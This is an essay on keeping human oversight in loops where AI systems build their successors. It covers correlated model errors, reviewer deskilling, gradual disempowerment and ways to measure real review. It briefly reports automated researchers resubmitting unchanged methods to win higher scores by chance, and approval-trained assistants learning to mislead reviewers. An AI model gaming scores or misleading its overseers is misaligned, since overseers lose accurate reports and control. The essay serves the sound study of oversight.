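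The best reply is to add independent checks and keep the earlier systems. If a second team that didn't use the assistant caught half of the faults that got through, each round would be 99% reliable, and the chance that all ten rounds went right would be 90%. If it caught nine-tenths of them, the chance would be 98%. Developers who discovered a fault after the tenth round could also trace its origin by testing the saved versions, and halving the range each time would take at most four tests.

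Going back can be expensive, though. If the fault began in round three, the developers would have to discard eight systems and recheck all the code, training data and tests that those systems had helped write. A company might well prefer to patch the newest system and hope that works. The developers also need a test that reveals the fault, ideally one that people wrote before the loop began and never showed to any of the systems.

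### When AI systems make the same mistakes

A second AI system is the cheapest check on the first, but it may not be very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem, since some wrong answers are tempting to people too.

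More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Using a checker from another company therefore helps less than one might hope. In a larger set of 349 models, two models of average accuracy with different makers and designs gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Having the same maker raised this figure by about seven percentage points, and having the same design raised it by about eight.

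*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

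Agreement between two systems is still some evidence that they are right. Suppose each wrongly answers 10% of yes-or-no questions about whether a plan is safe. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong on only about 1.2% of the questions where they agreed. If the second system instead repeated half of the first one's mistakes, they would be wrong on about 5.6%. That is better than the 10% error rate of one system alone, but much worse than an official would expect if she assumed independence.

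Errors can also spread from one system to the next. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when it matches the mistakes they tend to make. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. In a recursive loop, the judge is usually the older and weaker system. If developers trained its successor on those judgements, they would reward the successor for repeating the judge's mistakes.

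Defenders of recursion can reply that AI systems shouldn't be the only judges. People are less likely than a second model to make the same errors as the first, and a laboratory experiment or a computer-checked proof doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Developers can also measure how much two checkers' errors overlap by giving both the same planted faults and counting how many both miss.

### What happens to the human partner

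People can provide independent judgement only if working with AI doesn't erode it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026), a review by 30 researchers, describes three ways in which AI could weaken people's ability to reason and form accurate beliefs. AI systems can persuade or manipulate people, people can let AI do their thinking for them (cognitive offloading), and people and AI systems can learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues expect these processes to reinforce one another. They also think AI could greatly improve human reasoning, but not by default.

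Persuasion is a particular problem for recursion because the assistant explains its findings to the people who decide whether to trust its successor. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged from research up to February 2025 that AI text was already about as persuasive as human text, and models have improved since. An assistant trained on people's approval could mislead them without intending to, because it may learn to produce explanations that people accept whether or not the explanations are correct. Staff could partly protect themselves by testing the successor before they read the assistant's opinion of it.

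The experimental evidence for offloading is better. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. But the study excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with poor arithmetic could avoid exclusion by asking GPT-5.

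A second experiment used a short test to screen people, and among the 585 who remained the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Since people chose how to use it, the hints may not explain the difference. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a right answer, so the experiments may have measured lost motivation more than lost skill.

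Some effects appear in ordinary schooling too. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a school experiment with almost 1,000 teenagers. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor however they liked got 48% better grades in practice but did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor that guided students partly reduced this harm.

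The review distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an existing skill, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire one. Never-skilling may be the greater danger for institutions that manage rare risks. Today's senior epidemiologists learned by investigating ordinary outbreaks, but their successors may learn mainly by approving an AI system's investigations. *Innovating with Generative AI* warns that an organisation may not notice the missing skill until an unfamiliar problem requires judgement that nobody there has had to develop.

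Other studies found little or no harm. *When AI performs, what remains?* found that customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI system went down. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse on unaided follow-up questions, and those with less education did slightly better. However, the questions came immediately afterwards and did not require solving a new problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests why results differ. Later skill depended more closely on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

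Field evidence on experienced professionals is limited and comes mostly from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After Polish clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations done without AI in which experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But Margondai and colleagues report that the patients examined before and after the change differed, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

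*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 examinations. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, though the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI, but after they stopped, their detection rate was about the same as before they started, once adjusted for differences between patients.

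Research on pilots gives another reason for caution. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots mostly keep their manual flying skills after years of automation, but their mental skills decline. People also need mental skills to judge whether to trust a new AI system.

General training about AI may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. *Agents That Teach* (2026) lists more demanding proposals from aviation and medicine, including simulator exercises and a minimum amount of unaided practice. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds of study and found that using AI did not by itself teach them reliable ways to check its answers. It recommends alternating between work with and without AI, but did not test this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026)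 tested changes to an assistant's design and found that feedback prompting people to think about how they used AI reduced offloading.

Giving people hints and having them try a problem alone first therefore seem better than giving them ready answers, but these studies can't show whether unaided practice keeps experts sharp over many years. Such practice would still be a sensible precaution. If analysts judged one case in ten without AI, their agency would lose a little speed but learn whether their skills were slipping.

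### Competition against the slower step

Companies may be unwilling to give up even a little speed, and waiting for people becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves. Suppose one round of the loop takes ten days, eight for AI systems to build and test a successor and two for people to decide whether to trust it. A company that dropped the human decision would work 1.25 times as fast. If AI systems then became ten times faster, their part would take 0.8 days, and dropping the human decision would make the company 3.5 times as fast.

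*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same pressure could affect all of society. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence as AI systems replace people in the economy, the state and culture. Today people influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

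Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to those that let AI systems decide. Workers now receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn and spend a smaller share of the total, and companies would have less reason to provide what people want. Growth could stay strong for years while this happened. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

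Governments depend on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights, and that even dictators need people to staff their security forces. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used machines as police could ignore its citizens more safely, even if it still held elections.

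Culture has had a similar limit, because ideas need people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write for and learn from one another could keep such an idea alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it.

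Losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby against laws protecting workers. People could lose control in this way even if recursive collaboration succeeded technically, with every new system doing what its users asked.

Past machines did not have this effect, and most people became richer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. Another reply to the argument is that people will own the AI systems. Ownership might leave some people in control, but perhaps only a few, and owners who checked every decision would lose money to owners who did not. The argument describes a possible path without showing how likely it is. Bales studies a related danger, in which several harms from AI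 make one another worse. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help.

People might also notice the loss and reverse it while they still have votes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether current institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves in this way. If they don't, the danger is greater than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *AI for epistemics* raises the more hopeful possibility that feedback could also improve collective reasoning. Better tools for checking claims might lead to better decisions, including about AI.

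The most practical reply is to make the human step compulsory for everyone. Airlines compete on price, but none can save money by flying a large passenger jet with one pilot, because regulators forbid it. Governments could similarly require human approval before a company used a new AI system to build or test its successor. But Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A national rule would fail if the work moved abroad, and inspectors would find it much harder to check that a reviewer has thought about what she is signing than to check that a cockpit has two pilots.

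### Could safety work make failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise an objection to safety work in general. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall eventually. If someone gives her chalk to improve her grip, she will climb higher before she falls, and a fall that might have broken a few bones will kill her. Safety work on AI could have the same effect by preventing failures until AI systems are much more powerful.

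Their argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. For this purpose, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work increases how powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

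These premises imply that people shouldn't do AI safety work. Cappelen and colleagues find this highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Defenders of recursion expect each system to help make the next one safer, so that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly fine control, whereas causing damage does not. And even if AI's protective and harmful abilities grew at the same rate on average, a brief lead for the harmful ones could be disastrous.

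Whether the first premise is true depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of a serious failure stays at 2% a year, one is practically certain in the long run. If it starts at 2% and halves every year, the chance of one ever happening is only about 4%. Human fallibility may keep the risk from falling that far. But even if the risk never fell below 0.1% a year, it would take about 700 years at that level for a failure to become more likely than not. So the premise could be true in the very long run and still be a poor guide to this century.

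Reducing the chance of failure doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose that without safety work an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and that with safety work there is a 4% chance of a later failure that would kill ten million. Safety work would then raise the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 400,000.

But this comparison counts only the first failure. If companies continued after the early disaster, a larger one could follow, and nobody would have done the work to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar point about a terrorist who will certainly attack a town and a city, whether or not someone saves a village first. Saving the village makes the first attack larger but reduces the total number of deaths. They doubt that AI is like this because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent later ones. So the case against safety work is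 strongest if a small disaster would stop or greatly slow further development. AI companies kept going after the incidents of 2026, though those incidents were far smaller than the disasters in the argument.

The argument is also a useful warning about some kinds of safety work. A filter that hides a model's obvious mistakes but leaves its deeper faults uncorrected could work like chalk, by making a company more willing to give the model power. Cappelen and colleagues contrast chalk with handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Saving earlier systems and strictly limiting what a new system can access offer similar protection in the recursive loop.

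### Partners or approvers in name

In Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, people and AI systems choose problems and analyse errors together. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. The written records could look the same in both situations, because a person could still sign off on every decision.

The people who sign may not know which situation they are in. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, reports misperceptions about how much control they keep when they use generative AI. One recruiter was practising without ChatGPT in case she lost access, but people can take that kind of precaution only if they first notice the problem.

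Rejection rates are easy to collect. A reviewer who approves everything is probably not doing much reviewing, but a low rejection rate could also mean that the AI system's proposals are good. An institution could raise the rate just by telling staff to reject one proposal in twenty. Checking whether the rejected proposals were worse than the approved ones is more informative.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals have a serious fault, and two reviewers each reject 50. The first catches 12 of the faulty proposals and the second catches one. Rejecting 50 at random would also catch one on average, so the second reviewer adds nothing except delay. By this standard, the reviewer who vetoed 50 laboratory experiments did well. Only three of them were dangerous, but that was about eleven times as many as random vetoes would have caught.

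Checking whether a rejection was right takes some effort, because nobody carries out the rejected proposal. A second team could examine a sample of approved and rejected proposals without knowing which were which. Several other signs are easier to observe.

| What to observe | People are still partners | People approve in name |
|---|---|---|
| After a rejection | The plan changes or stops | Someone resubmits it until it passes |
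| Time spent | Harder cases take longer | Every case takes about the same time |
| Explanations | Reviewers can defend a decision without AI help | Reviewers repeat the system's summary |
| Choice of projects | People start and stop projects for their own reasons | People choose from the system's list |
| AI system unavailable | Staff can keep essential work going | Work stops |

Even a careful reviewer can approve a bad plan if it is resubmitted often enough. If she has a 90% chance of rejecting it each time, and her decisions are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. Some of the automated researchers in Anthropic's experiment similarly resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a higher score by chance. Inspectors should count how many versions of a plan a reviewer saw before she approved it.

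Changes over time are also informative. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of proposals one year and 1% a few years later. If they still catch 60% of the faults their institution plants to test them, the AI system has probably improved. If they now catch only 10% of equally difficult planted faults, the low rejection rate is a sign that they have stopped checking.
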